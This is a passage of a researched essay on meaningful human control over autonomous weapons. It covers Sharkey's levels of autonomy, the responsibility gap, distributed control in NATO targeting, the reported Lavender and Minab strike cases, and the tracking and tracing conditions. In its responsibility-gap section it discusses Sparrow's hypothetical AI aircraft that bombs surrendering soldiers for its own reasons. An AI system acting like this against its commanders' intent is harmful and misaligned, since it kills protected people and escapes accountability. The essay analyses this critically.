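# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons: the two-tier account and the responsibility of designers and defence contractors

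## Autonomous weapons and the question of who answers for them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces already own some, mostly for shooting down incoming missiles or hunting radar stations. Whoever launches such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, and since the early 2000s lawyers, philosophers and diplomats have argued about who controls it and who should answer when it kills the wrong people. Much of the argument concerns "meaningful human control", the kind and degree of human control needed for a weapon's use to be acceptable and for someone to answer for it. Many writers look for that control at the moment of attack. The philosopher Steven Umbrello, in a two-tier account published in 2021, also looks for it earlier, in military planning and engineering design. If Umbrello is right, the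 engineers and firms that build a weapon may share responsibility for what it does.

Autonomous weapons have no internationally agreed definition, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2026), but two influential definitions are similar. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines them as weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, adopted in 2012, covers weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...", as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time. The definition in the directive's 2023 edition begins the same way, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon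 reviews* (2023). That wording may change, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

Other governments have defined autonomous weapons much more narrowly. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, collected twelve official definitions from 2012 to 2020. Britain's applied only to a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which fitted no weapon then in service. China's, from 2018, required among other things that nobody could switch the weapon off once it had started and that it would kill regardless of the circumstances. A government that defines autonomous weapons this way can oppose them without restricting its own programmes, as the British campaign group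 Article 36 complained about its own government.

The American definition, by contrast, is too broad. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, point out that it covers Israel's Iron Dome, a rocket interception system that almost nobody objects to, and arguably even landmines. It also covers the Israeli Harpy NG, which can circle over an assigned area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to destroy. The Harpy worries them a good deal, because a radar can move next to a school in that time. For questions of responsibility, the broad definition is still more useful because it covers weapons that armies actually have.

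### Sharkey's five levels

Humans and machines can divide the work of targeting in many ways between the extremes of a rifle and a Harpy. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, adapted a scale from research on how people supervise machinery. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018), he gave a verdict on each level.

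| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about the target before starting any attack | The ideal |
| 2 | A program offers a list of targets and a human chooses | Acceptable if the human has the time and attention to deliberate |
| 3 | A program picks the target and a human must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program picks the target and a human has a limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
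| 5 | A program picks the target and starts the attack with no human involved | Unacceptable |

Sharkey objects to level 3, even though a human must still approve the attack, because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion and stop looking for evidence against it. He cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators who only approved or refused the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when the computer was wrong. He considers level 4 worse because the attack goes ahead unless someone objects in time.

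Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019, 2021) have reused the scale with small but important changes. In the 2019 version, the human at level 4 supervises the weapon and can abort its attack, with no mention of a countdown. In the 2021 version, the program at level 5 attacks on the basis of mission goals that people set when they planned or activated it. Sharkey's wording, "without human involvement", leaves out the people who decided what the weapon was for and where and when to send it.

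Amoroso and Tamburrini call limits set in advance "boxed autonomy". They think such limits fall short of meaningful human control unless the box is so small, in space and time, that one can reliably trace each choice of target to a person. Umbrello, by contrast, holds that a level 5 weapon can remain under meaningful human control, given the right planning and design.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

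Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013. According to Lena Trabucco, a specialist in international law writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Article 36 asked for three things in its first report. The people who plan and launch an attack should have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A human should take some positive action to start the attack. Those who weigh the information and carry out the attack should be accountable for the outcome.

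Three years later Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, a managing partner of Article 36, wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats meeting in Geneva. They derive the requirement from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clearly understanding what is happening, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The second premise explains why approval at level 3 may be worth so little. The first appears to rule out level 5, but only if control has to be present at the moment of attack, and Roff and Moyes leave open how far away in distance or time a person may be and still have control. They also leave open how far engineers can program human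 control into the machine. Umbrello's account answers both questions.

Roff and Moyes say that the word "meaningful" serves mainly as a sign that the concept still needs a definition. Amoroso and Tamburrini count this vagueness as part of the concept's diplomatic success, because governments that disagree about almost everything else can discuss it. Official wording has stayed vague too. The American directive of 2012 refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, one British policy document requires "appropriate human oversight" while another refers to meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement", and NATO has its own wording on judgment and care. In September 2025, forty-two states endorsed meaningful human control by name in a joint statement to the expert group in Geneva. A United Nations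 (2026) transcript shows the group adopting its final report a year later. None of these phrases is specific enough for an engineer to build a weapon to. Roff and Moyes noted in 2016 that designers had no agreed form of control to build in.

Amoroso and Tamburrini try to define meaningful human control by the three functions it should serve. First, a human must act as a fail-safe, able to stop a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or doing excessive damage. This is necessary because machine vision fails in ways that human vision does not; researchers have made image-recognition systems mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Second, a human must be an "accountability attractor", someone a court could hold criminally responsible if the weapon's use breaches international law. Third, a human must be a "moral agency enactor", so that a moral agent, and never an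 artefact, makes decisions about people's lives, bodies and property.

The middle function is the contested one. Trabucco objects to Article 36's demand for accountability because she thinks accountability, even if desirable, is not part of control: it comes after the attack and does not affect how the weapon behaves. Her objection applies equally to the accountability attractor. Roff and Moyes argue that people who expect to face consequences act differently beforehand, which would answer her objection. Their argument seems right if people do expect the consequences to reach them. Commanders have reason to expect this, but whether designers should face consequences at all is disputed.

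### The responsibility gap

Understanding the dispute requires two conditions that philosophers since Aristotle have usually set for moral responsibility. The control condition is that what happened depended on what the person freely did. The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and its likely consequences. A gunner whose gun fires because of an electrical fault lacks control. A gunner who shells a school that the map marks as a barracks has control but lacks knowledge, and we excuse the gunner unless checking the map was part of the job. Negligence matters so much for people who build things because ignorance that results from carelessness does not excuse them.

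Responsibility can also be backward-looking or forward-looking. Backward-looking responsibility is being answerable for what has happened, and it brings blame, punishment or a duty to make amends. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to make things go well in the future, such as an engineer's duty to test a target-recognition program on school buses before anyone buys it. A person can have one without the other. For example, an engineer who discovers a flaw that nobody could have foreseen has a duty to fix it but is not to blame for introducing it. Whether designers have duties and whether anyone may blame them for a death are therefore separate questions that need separate arguments.

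The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in a 2004 article, *The Responsibility Gap*, about learning machines in general. Matthias observed that responsibility for an ordinary machine is fairly clear. If the machine works as the manufacturer specified, the operator is responsible for what they do with it. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that learns upsets this division because the rules it acts on can keep changing during use. At some point neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict its behaviour or step in to correct it, so neither has the control that responsibility requires. If the machine then causes harm, it seems that someone should be held responsible, but no one meets that requirement.

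In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) applies the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and are plainly trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot who did this with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom they should charge when the machine made the decision.

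The question matters because, according to Sparrow, fighting justly requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths that occur. One reason is respect for the enemy. Without such responsibility "we treat our enemy like vermin", and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided and why. Another reason is practical, since rules such as the one against attacking civilians presuppose someone who can obey or break them. Sparrow accepts that accidents for which no one is to blame happen in every war, but objects to a weapon that makes such cases typical.

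Sparrow first considers the programmers, and argues that blaming them is fair only if they were negligent. He gives two reasons why they might not have been. First, they may have told the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case whoever still sends it into battle takes on the responsibility. Second, a weapon that learns from its surroundings may make choices that its programmers neither encouraged nor foresaw. Holding them responsible for those choices would be like holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home. Sparrow considers the second reason more important, but the first may matter just as much for defence contractors, because any firm can include such a warning when it sells a weapon.

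Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, and Sparrow grants that this works for many weapons. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and answers for them. The same would hold for an autonomous weapon if autonomy were only another kind of inaccuracy, but the weapon's advertised advantage is that it chooses its own targets. The more independently it chooses, the less its orders determine what it does, and at some point the officer would be taking the blame for decisions outside their control.

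The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that holding someone morally responsible means regarding them as a fit object of praise or blame, and so of reward or punishment. To be punished, an offender must be able to suffer in a way that would move us to pity and oblige us to make amends if we had punished the wrong one. Sparrow expects no weapon to meet that condition in the foreseeable future. A weapon that did would be a moral person, so if it were sent to die in a soldier's place, a person would still die.

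Sparrow compares the result to the use of child soldiers. A child with a rifle acts too independently for the commander to control each shot, but lacks the understanding that would make punishment fitting. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons will reach the same middle ground and stay there. An army could decree that the commander answers for everything. That would avoid wronging the enemy dead, but at the risk of treating its own officer unjustly, and Sparrow concludes that deploying such weapons is unethical. Requiring a human to approve every shot would avoid the problem for a while. Sparrow doubts that armies will keep to this requirement, because combat is getting too fast for human decisions and the radio links needed for approval are an obvious target.

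How much this proves depends on how much autonomy a weapon has. Sparrow says that the weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery, and he deliberately leaves the point at which the comparison fails vague. Amoroso and Tamburrini offer a version that requires far less autonomy, based on what people can know about how the weapon will behave. A commander who sends even a fairly simple weapon into a crowded and changing battlefield may be unable to predict what it will meet or how its sensors will misread the scene, and could plausibly plead ignorance afterwards. The people who supervised, manufactured, programmed or legally reviewed the weapon could do the same, each citing their small role, the complexity of the system or the impossibility of testing for every situation. Because criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge, there might be no one to convict for an act that would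 be a war crime if a soldier did it.

According to both versions, each candidate for responsibility, considered separately, has an excuse. Sparrow in particular asks whether the officer may be held "entirely responsible", and does not consider whether several people might share responsibility.

### Who makes a weapon

Sparrow's "programmer" stands for many people. A government buyer, usually a defence ministry, writes the requirements and pays. A main contractor takes the order and assembles the system, while subcontractors supply parts such as the radar, the warhead or the image-recognition software. Engineers and programmers at these firms decide how the weapon will tell a tank from a bus and what it will do when the sensor data are unclear. Testers try it out, and lawyers review whether the state may use it. Commanders then decide where to send it, and operators launch it. The Department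 of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* applies to this whole sequence, from design and development through acquisition and testing to use. But a department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* placed responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself", and did not mention the people who wrote the software. When so many people contribute to a result, it is hard to say which of them should answer for it, a difficulty Trabucco calls by its common name, the problem of many hands.

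In this debate, "industrial designers" are the engineers, programmers and firms that design and build weapons. Who the term covers depends on what counts as a weapon, and that definition may be widening. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, a company that writes only such software would be a weapon maker.

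## A planned air strike: control spread across military planning

Merel Ekelhof doubts that the pilot who releases a bomb has much control over the attack, even though the pilot seems to have the clearest control of anyone involved. Ekelhof, a researcher at VU University Amsterdam, spoke with more than fifty people involved in military targeting. In her best-known example, which includes no autonomous weapon, a pilot flies an F-16 to bomb a military compound at night, in heavy rain and under thick cloud. The bombs are JDAMs, which use satellite signals to steer themselves to a set of coordinates. Ekelhof described the mission in the ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapons* (2018) and developed the argument in a journal article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019).

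### The briefing and the six steps

Before take-off, the pilot receives a package containing a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of collateral damage (the expected harm to civilians and their property), a recommendation of which weapons to use and how many, the point the bombs should hit, and the weather forecast. The expected damage is low, as long as the mission follows precautions the planners have already chosen. The pilot studies the package but gathers none of the intelligence and does none of the legal analysis. The mission then has six steps.

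| Step | What happens | Who decides | What the pilot can see or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | The aircraft flies to the weapon's envelope, the area within which the bomb can effectively reach its target | Planners, who set the coordinates in advance | The pilot navigates and has nothing to search for |
| Fix | Someone must confirm that this is the right target | Staff at headquarters, who approved it before take-off | The pilot typically cannot see the compound and relies on the aircraft, the bomb's guidance and the earlier approval |
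| Track | The identification has to stay current | Nobody, since a compound does not move | The pilot keeps flying towards the envelope |
| Target | Someone must weigh the law, the risk to civilians and the risk to friendly forces | Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander, who did so during planning | The pilot enters the coordinates and the bomb's angle and speed of impact, and may have permission to strike without calling in |
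| Engage | The bomb's computer suggests when to release, and the bomb then guides itself | The pilot, at the computer's suggestion | The pilot presses the release switch, probably without seeing the target or its surroundings |
| Assess | The military works out what the strike did | Other units, which often have to collect more evidence | The pilot may be able to report only that the bomb hit |

The pilot could presumably still refuse to press the switch, but can see little that would give a reason to refuse. If the compound had become a hospital since someone last photographed it, the pilot would still bomb it.

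The pilot looks very much like the person Roff and Moyes describe, who presses a button because a computer indicates it. Ekelhof thinks one can argue either way about whether the pilot has meaningful control. The pilot makes no informed judgement about the target, but releases a particular weapon at a known target, expects a known effect, and has been told enough to think the attack lawful. She thinks the right question is whether the military organisation as a whole has control over its important targeting decisions. In her example, many people make those decisions at different times, and she calls this distributed control.

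### The targeting cycle

Most of the decisions come long before the flight. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) traces them through the targeting cycle, which NATO forces use to choose targets, attack them and judge the results. Before the cycle starts, the ambassadors of the member states agree on political aims, restrictions and broad sets of permitted targets. In the first of six phases, the commander of the whole force turns these into military objectives and tasks. In the second, staff analyse, check and nominate possible targets and rank them in a list. In the third, specialists match each target with a means of attack. The remaining phases assign forces, carry out the mission and assess it, so the pilot's six steps all come near the end of the cycle.

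Ekelhof points out that staff may approve a target before anyone has considered which weapon to use on it. The decision that this compound may be destroyed is arguably the most important one in the mission, but a rule requiring human control over weapons would not cover it, because at that stage the decision isn't connected to any weapon. She estimates that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work, yet the debate about autonomous weapons has concentrated on the operator and the machine.

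The process can also go wrong without any software. Ekelhof quotes a US Air Force warning that staff caught up in the daily routine may lose sight of the objectives, so that the work becomes "blind target servicing". NATO has repeatedly run out of prepared targets within days or weeks of starting an operation, which gives planners a reason to put speed ahead of care when preparing more.

If Ekelhof is right, replacing the pilot with a machine would remove less human control from this mission than one might expect. Umbrello bases the first of his two tiers, the operational tier, on this example.

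### Himmelreich on the commander

When control over a strike is distributed, it is still unclear who should answer if the strike kills the wrong people. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues for holding the commander responsible, which Sparrow thought might be unjust. In Himmelreich's example, a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets. The drone bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have indicated that they want to surrender, because it mistakes them for legitimate targets. In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft killed such soldiers for reasons of its own.

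His argument depends on a definition of control. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order the commander can give such that:

1. if the commander gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
2. if the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

An order to bomb a certain compound at a certain time meets both conditions, provided that the weapon is reliable. The strike Ekelhof describes is such a case, and it meets them whether a pilot or a machine flies it. The order to patrol does not meet the first condition for any particular target, because in slightly different circumstances the drone would have bombed something else, or nothing. The commander still controls a more general outcome, that the drone goes out and bombs some target or none. Himmelreich calls this outcome probabilistic, meaning that the commander controls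 whether anyone is exposed to the risk of being bombed.

Himmelreich argues that people can be responsible for a death when they control only the risk of it. He imagines a killer with two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. A killer has bad intentions and a military commander may not, so Himmelreich adds a second case, in which a mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die. The rescue commander meant well and may even have decided correctly, but must still answer for taking the risk. Military commanders can also know the risk of using a weapon, because anyone can foresee that it will sometimes misidentify a target, and armies test weapons to find out how often.

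I think this works against the claim that the commander has no control, but it gives the victims less than Sparrow asked for. The relatives of the dead soldiers could learn who sent the drone and why, but not who decided to kill people who were surrendering, because nobody decided that. Himmelreich accepts that the commander is responsible for the risk and not for the bombing as such. He also distinguishes having to answer for something from deserving blame for it. He leaves open when a commander deserves blame, and how improbable a result can be before it falls outside the risk the commander took.

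Himmelreich also leaves open what changes when a complex organisation makes the decision. His model gives each officer a separate area of command. In Ekelhof's strike, a legal adviser might be able to stop the attack by objecting, but could not bring it about by approving. The adviser therefore meets the second condition but not the first. Himmelreich offers his definition only as a sufficient condition for control, so failing to meet it does not show that the adviser lacks control. His argument supports the responsibility of the person who gives the order, but provides little basis for judging the responsibility of everyone else in the chain.

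### Is distributed control enough?

Ekelhof's findings could also support a gloomier conclusion. If the pilot only flies to a point and presses a switch, perhaps armed forces had already given up meaningful human control before autonomous weapons arrived. The political theorist Elke Schwarz provides grounds for this worry in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*. Schwarz argues that a moral agent must be able to take responsibility, not just be assigned it, and that this requires adequate knowledge, some ability to foresee the results, and a decision that is really the agent's own. Schwarz thinks people find it harder to take responsibility, or to feel the weight of a decision to kill, when the decision is spread over many interfaces and components.

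Schwarz names three obstacles with systems that use artificial intelligence. People defer to computers, as Sharkey also warned. They often cannot tell how a program reached its result. For example, researchers trained an image-recognition network to tell wolves from dogs, but it had learned to detect snow in the background. The programs also work too fast for anyone to deliberate.

None of this fully applies to the F-16 mission, because the pilot defers mostly to other people, which Schwarz concedes is different from deferring to a program. An operator who receives a doubtful order probably knows something about the commander's training, preferences and biases, and can use that knowledge to decide whether to challenge the order. The operator has no such knowledge about an opaque program. In a chain of people, the lawyer can also read the file, and the weapons specialist can question the damage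 estimate.

Still, the example cannot show that distributed control is enough, because Ekelhof describes a routine mission in which the planners got everything right. It shows where the decisions were made, but not whether anyone would have noticed a mistake. Ekelhof says that meaningful human control could still set the threshold for acceptable conduct. I think her argument establishes that the threshold should apply to the organisation, though it leaves open how many existing organisations would meet it.

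### Targets found during the attack

A fixed compound is also the easiest case. Soldiers distinguish deliberate targeting, which they plan in advance, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets they did not expect or found too late to plan for. In a dynamic mission, the briefing may include little more than an area to fly in and a time to be there. Details of a target follow by radio, and Ekelhof says they can be so sparse that the pilot does not know what kind of target it is.

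Ekelhof holds that control is also distributed in missions where targets appear only once the mission is under way, since commanders still set the objectives and the rules of engagement. That seems right, but whereas someone looked at the compound and approved it as a target, here the planners have approved only a kind of target. Someone still has to decide whether the truck on the road belongs to that kind. At present this may be the pilot, a controller on the ground or an officer at headquarters. If an autonomous weapon decides, that human judgement is lost, and better planning cannot fully replace it because the planners do not know about the truck. As in Himmelreich's patrol order, the commander controls the risk but not the choice of target. Ekelhof's conclusion therefore applies to these missions only in a weaker form.

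Some military researchers would accept the weaker form. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, think the demand for control assumes that people will micromanage their machines. They propose modelling the relationship between people and machines on mission command, in which leaders state their intent, set a limit on risk and trust subordinates to work out the rest. But mission command among soldiers depends on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the problem. When Hepworth and colleagues ask whether machines can satisfy several of its principles, they answer "yes and no".

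### When software helps to choose the target

Ekelhof's account is awkward for armed forces that promise to keep a human "in the loop" when a weapon fires. If the important decisions come earlier, software that takes over some of the earlier work may matter more than software that releases the bomb, as Ekelhof herself concluded in 2018. A program that selects which images an analyst sees, or labels a person in them as hostile, influences everyone who works on the target afterwards.

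According to Ekelhof, one person would need 24 years without sleep to watch the drone footage from 2008 alone, and American analysts were spending 80 per cent of their time on chores such as counting objects and typing the results into spreadsheets. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to automate some of this work. Software of this kind is called decision support. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish it from autonomous weapons, which act when an attack is carried out, because decision support can be used at several phases of the targeting cycle. They add that the distinction can be unclear.

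The best-known case is Lavender, a program the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024 +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on six Israeli intelligence officers, whose account Dawn reprinted. Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how many characteristics they shared with known militants, according to Fortune's (2024) summary of the report. At one point the program's list of suspects held as many as 37,000 people. The army reportedly knew that the program was right about 90 per cent of the time. In the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one officer described the human role as a "rubber stamp", with about 20 seconds for each target, mostly to check that the person was male.

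If one in ten of the 37,000 people on the list was there by mistake, that is 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, a single analyst would need about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks, to check the whole list.

The Israeli military rejects much of this account. Its rules require analysts to "conduct independent examinations" of each target, according to a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database. It also denies that the list was one of confirmed militants whom soldiers could attack. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who call the programs a "very preliminary" part of the process and say that legal advisers and senior intelligence officers then review the targets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems, but that the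 evidence suggests the army used the systems more for speed than for accuracy.

Both sides describe distributed control. The defenders list the later stages at which someone could have caught an error, while the officers say that in practice nobody had time to. An organisation chart cannot settle this disagreement. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) suggests the more useful approach of asking what was verified at each stage: who legally counts as a target, whether this person fits that description, and whether the person at this location is the one on the list. Confirming that someone is male does almost nothing to establish that he fits the legal description of a target.

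Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, use the reported Israeli practice to dispute the idea that decision support merely assists people. They argue that such systems now take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, the core of the cycle's second phase, and that this can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences. The main causes they examine are cognitive bias, system errors and speed. In *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), Dorsey extends the argument to proportionality, the legal requirement that expected civilian harm not be excessive compared with the military advantage. She worries that a computed estimate may replace the judgement it should inform. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that lack of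 time is not a legal excuse for an army that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets.

### The school at Minab

The strike by Tomahawk missiles on an elementary school in the town of Minab is a firmer case than Lavender and much closer to Ekelhof's example. It happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026); Iranian authorities reported at least 175. At least 123 of the dead were children, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Like the F-16's bombs, the missiles flew to coordinates that planners had chosen in advance.

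The school had once been part of a neighbouring military base. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base, and it had its own entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink, according to Just Security. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still listed the building as military. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used those data to create the target coordinates, according to preliminary findings of a military investigation reported by The New York Times (2026). CNN's sources later said that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

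American analysts did notice the changes to the site in 2019, but they recorded them in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, according to American reporting on the Pentagon's review, summarised by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). According to the same reporting, some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. The system is a targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven, and its contractor, Palantir, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

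It is still unclear how much the software contributed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, but the Pentagon has not published its review. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that would have been little safeguard, because whoever approved the strike, like Ekelhof's pilot, relied on other people's work and had no independent view of the building. Control was distributed here too, but the information that the building was a school never reached the people who needed it, and each group could assume that another was responsible for checking.

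Central Command has since tightened its procedures and begun to use more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These changes might catch the next outdated record, but staff will also have to rely on another program, and they will need to know what its makers designed it to detect.

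## Tracking and tracing: control built in by designers

Staff who rely on a program to catch outdated records need to know what its makers designed it to catch, and the makers need to know how much the staff will rely on it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) made this mutual dependence part of a theory of control. The two philosophers, then both at Delft University of Technology, wanted a definition that engineers could design systems to meet. They set two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, which are the basis of the design tier, the second tier in Umbrello's account.

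### From guidance control to machines

The two conditions are based on a theory about people. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that a person is morally responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it, which has two parts. First, the mechanism that produces the action must respond to reasons, meaning that a person acting through it would recognise a strong reason to act differently, and act on it, in a broad enough range of circumstances. Second, the mechanism must be the person's own, in the sense that they have taken responsibility for it.

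Someone with agoraphobia who sees good reason to go outside and help an injured stranger, but can't leave the house, fails the first part. A brainwashed person may respond very well to reasons, but fails the second part because the reasons are the brainwasher's. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because they knew the coin was random when they chose to rely on it.

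Fischer and Ravizza's theory is compatibilist, meaning that people can be responsible even if their actions have ordinary causes. Handing part of a decision to a machine therefore does not automatically end anyone's responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism through which people act beyond one person's head to include a weapon, its interfaces and its operators. They then turn each half of guidance control into a condition on this larger system.

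### Tracking

The first half becomes the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond demonstrably to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however much software and equipment separates people from the system's effects.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain what "respond" means using Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a belief counts as knowledge only if it varies with the facts. Suppose a television viewer sees Federer win the Wimbledon final, unaware that rain has stopped play and the BBC is showing last year's match. Federer then wins this year's final too. The viewer's belief that Federer won this year is true and well supported, but it is not knowledge, because the viewer would have believed it even if he had lost.

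Applied to a system that checks a target for children, this gives two requirements:

1. if children were present, the system would report them, and
2. if no children were present, the system would not report any.

Tracking and tracing both concern what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record is not enough to show that a system meets either condition. For example, a neural network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background gave good results, but it would have mistaken a dog in the snow for a wolf.

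A weapon has to track people's reasons as well as the facts. If its commanders would call off an attack when they saw children, it must detect the children and hold its fire. No sensor is perfect, so someone has to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave that threshold open.

### Tracing

Tracing comes from the second half of guidance control. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible action at the moment of a crash, but we trace their responsibility back to the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from one person's earlier choices to a chain of people and machines. A pilot has a duty to check the aircraft's systems before relying on them, but depends on engineers and inspectors to make that possible. If the engineers or inspectors fail, responsibility for an accident may trace back to them. Designers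 therefore have a duty to build systems that users can check.

The condition requires at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who:

1. understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and
2. understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects because of their role.

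The same person must meet both requirements. Programmers might know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they were poorly trained. Between them they have all the necessary understanding, and nobody intends any harm, but no single person meets both requirements, so there is a responsibility gap.

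Trabucco objected that accountability comes after an attack and so cannot be part of control. Tracing answers this objection because it requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm beforehand. It also limits how much control military planning can provide alone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an argument by M. Roorda, close to Ekelhof's, that commanders keep control of an autonomous weapon if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launching it. They agree that people can exercise control from a distance, but doubt that the procedures are enough. A general would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon could comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether anyone could switch it off in time, and following the procedures may not give the general the knowledge to do so.

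### A car that obeyed its driver

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) applies the theory to a 2016 crash. A Tesla Model S was steering itself in "autopilot" mode when its sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The driver was supposed to stay alert and take over when necessary, but did not, and the crash killed him. Tesla argued that the car had behaved according to its limited capabilities and that the driver had not monitored it properly.

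The driver had control throughout in one sense, because the car would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he intended to arrive safely, and the car did not respond to that intention. It did not detect the lorry, and it was not built to detect that its driver was no longer ready to intervene. A car designed differently could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane after he ignored its warnings. The car therefore failed the tracking condition. It is also doubtful that the tracing condition was met, since the driver may not have understood the limits of the car or of his own attention.

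Changing the facts of the case shows that a system can meet either condition without the other. If the driver had been an engineer who knew exactly what the sensors could miss, accepted responsibility and looked away anyway, tracing would hold but the car would still fail tracking. Suppose instead that the car can recognise lorries and pull over safely, and responds well to its driver's reasons on ordinary roads. The manufacturer knows that it cannot cope with snow, but disclaims responsibility for accidents in the terms of sale. The driver accepts responsibility but thinks the car can handle any weather. This car passes tracking on ordinary roads but fails tracing, because nobody both understands it and accepts responsibility for it.

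The brake pedal served as a stop button, and it worked. A stop button gives control only to someone who knows there is something to stop, has time to press it and is still alert after a long period of doing nothing. A person supervising a weapon with an abort switch but no view of the target would be in a worse position than the driver.

### Proximal and distal reasons

The driver's intention to brake is more closely related to the car's movements than his plan to arrive safely. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call the first kind of reason proximal and the second distal. Proximal reasons are simpler and usually closer in time to what the system does. Distal reasons are more general, and include plans, values, laws and social norms. Several reasons can explain the same movement. For example, a car may turn right because its driver wants to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well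 at work the next day.

They suggest a simple policy for a machine that could recognise such reasons:

1. respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one, and
2. among the reasons that remain, respond to the most proximal.

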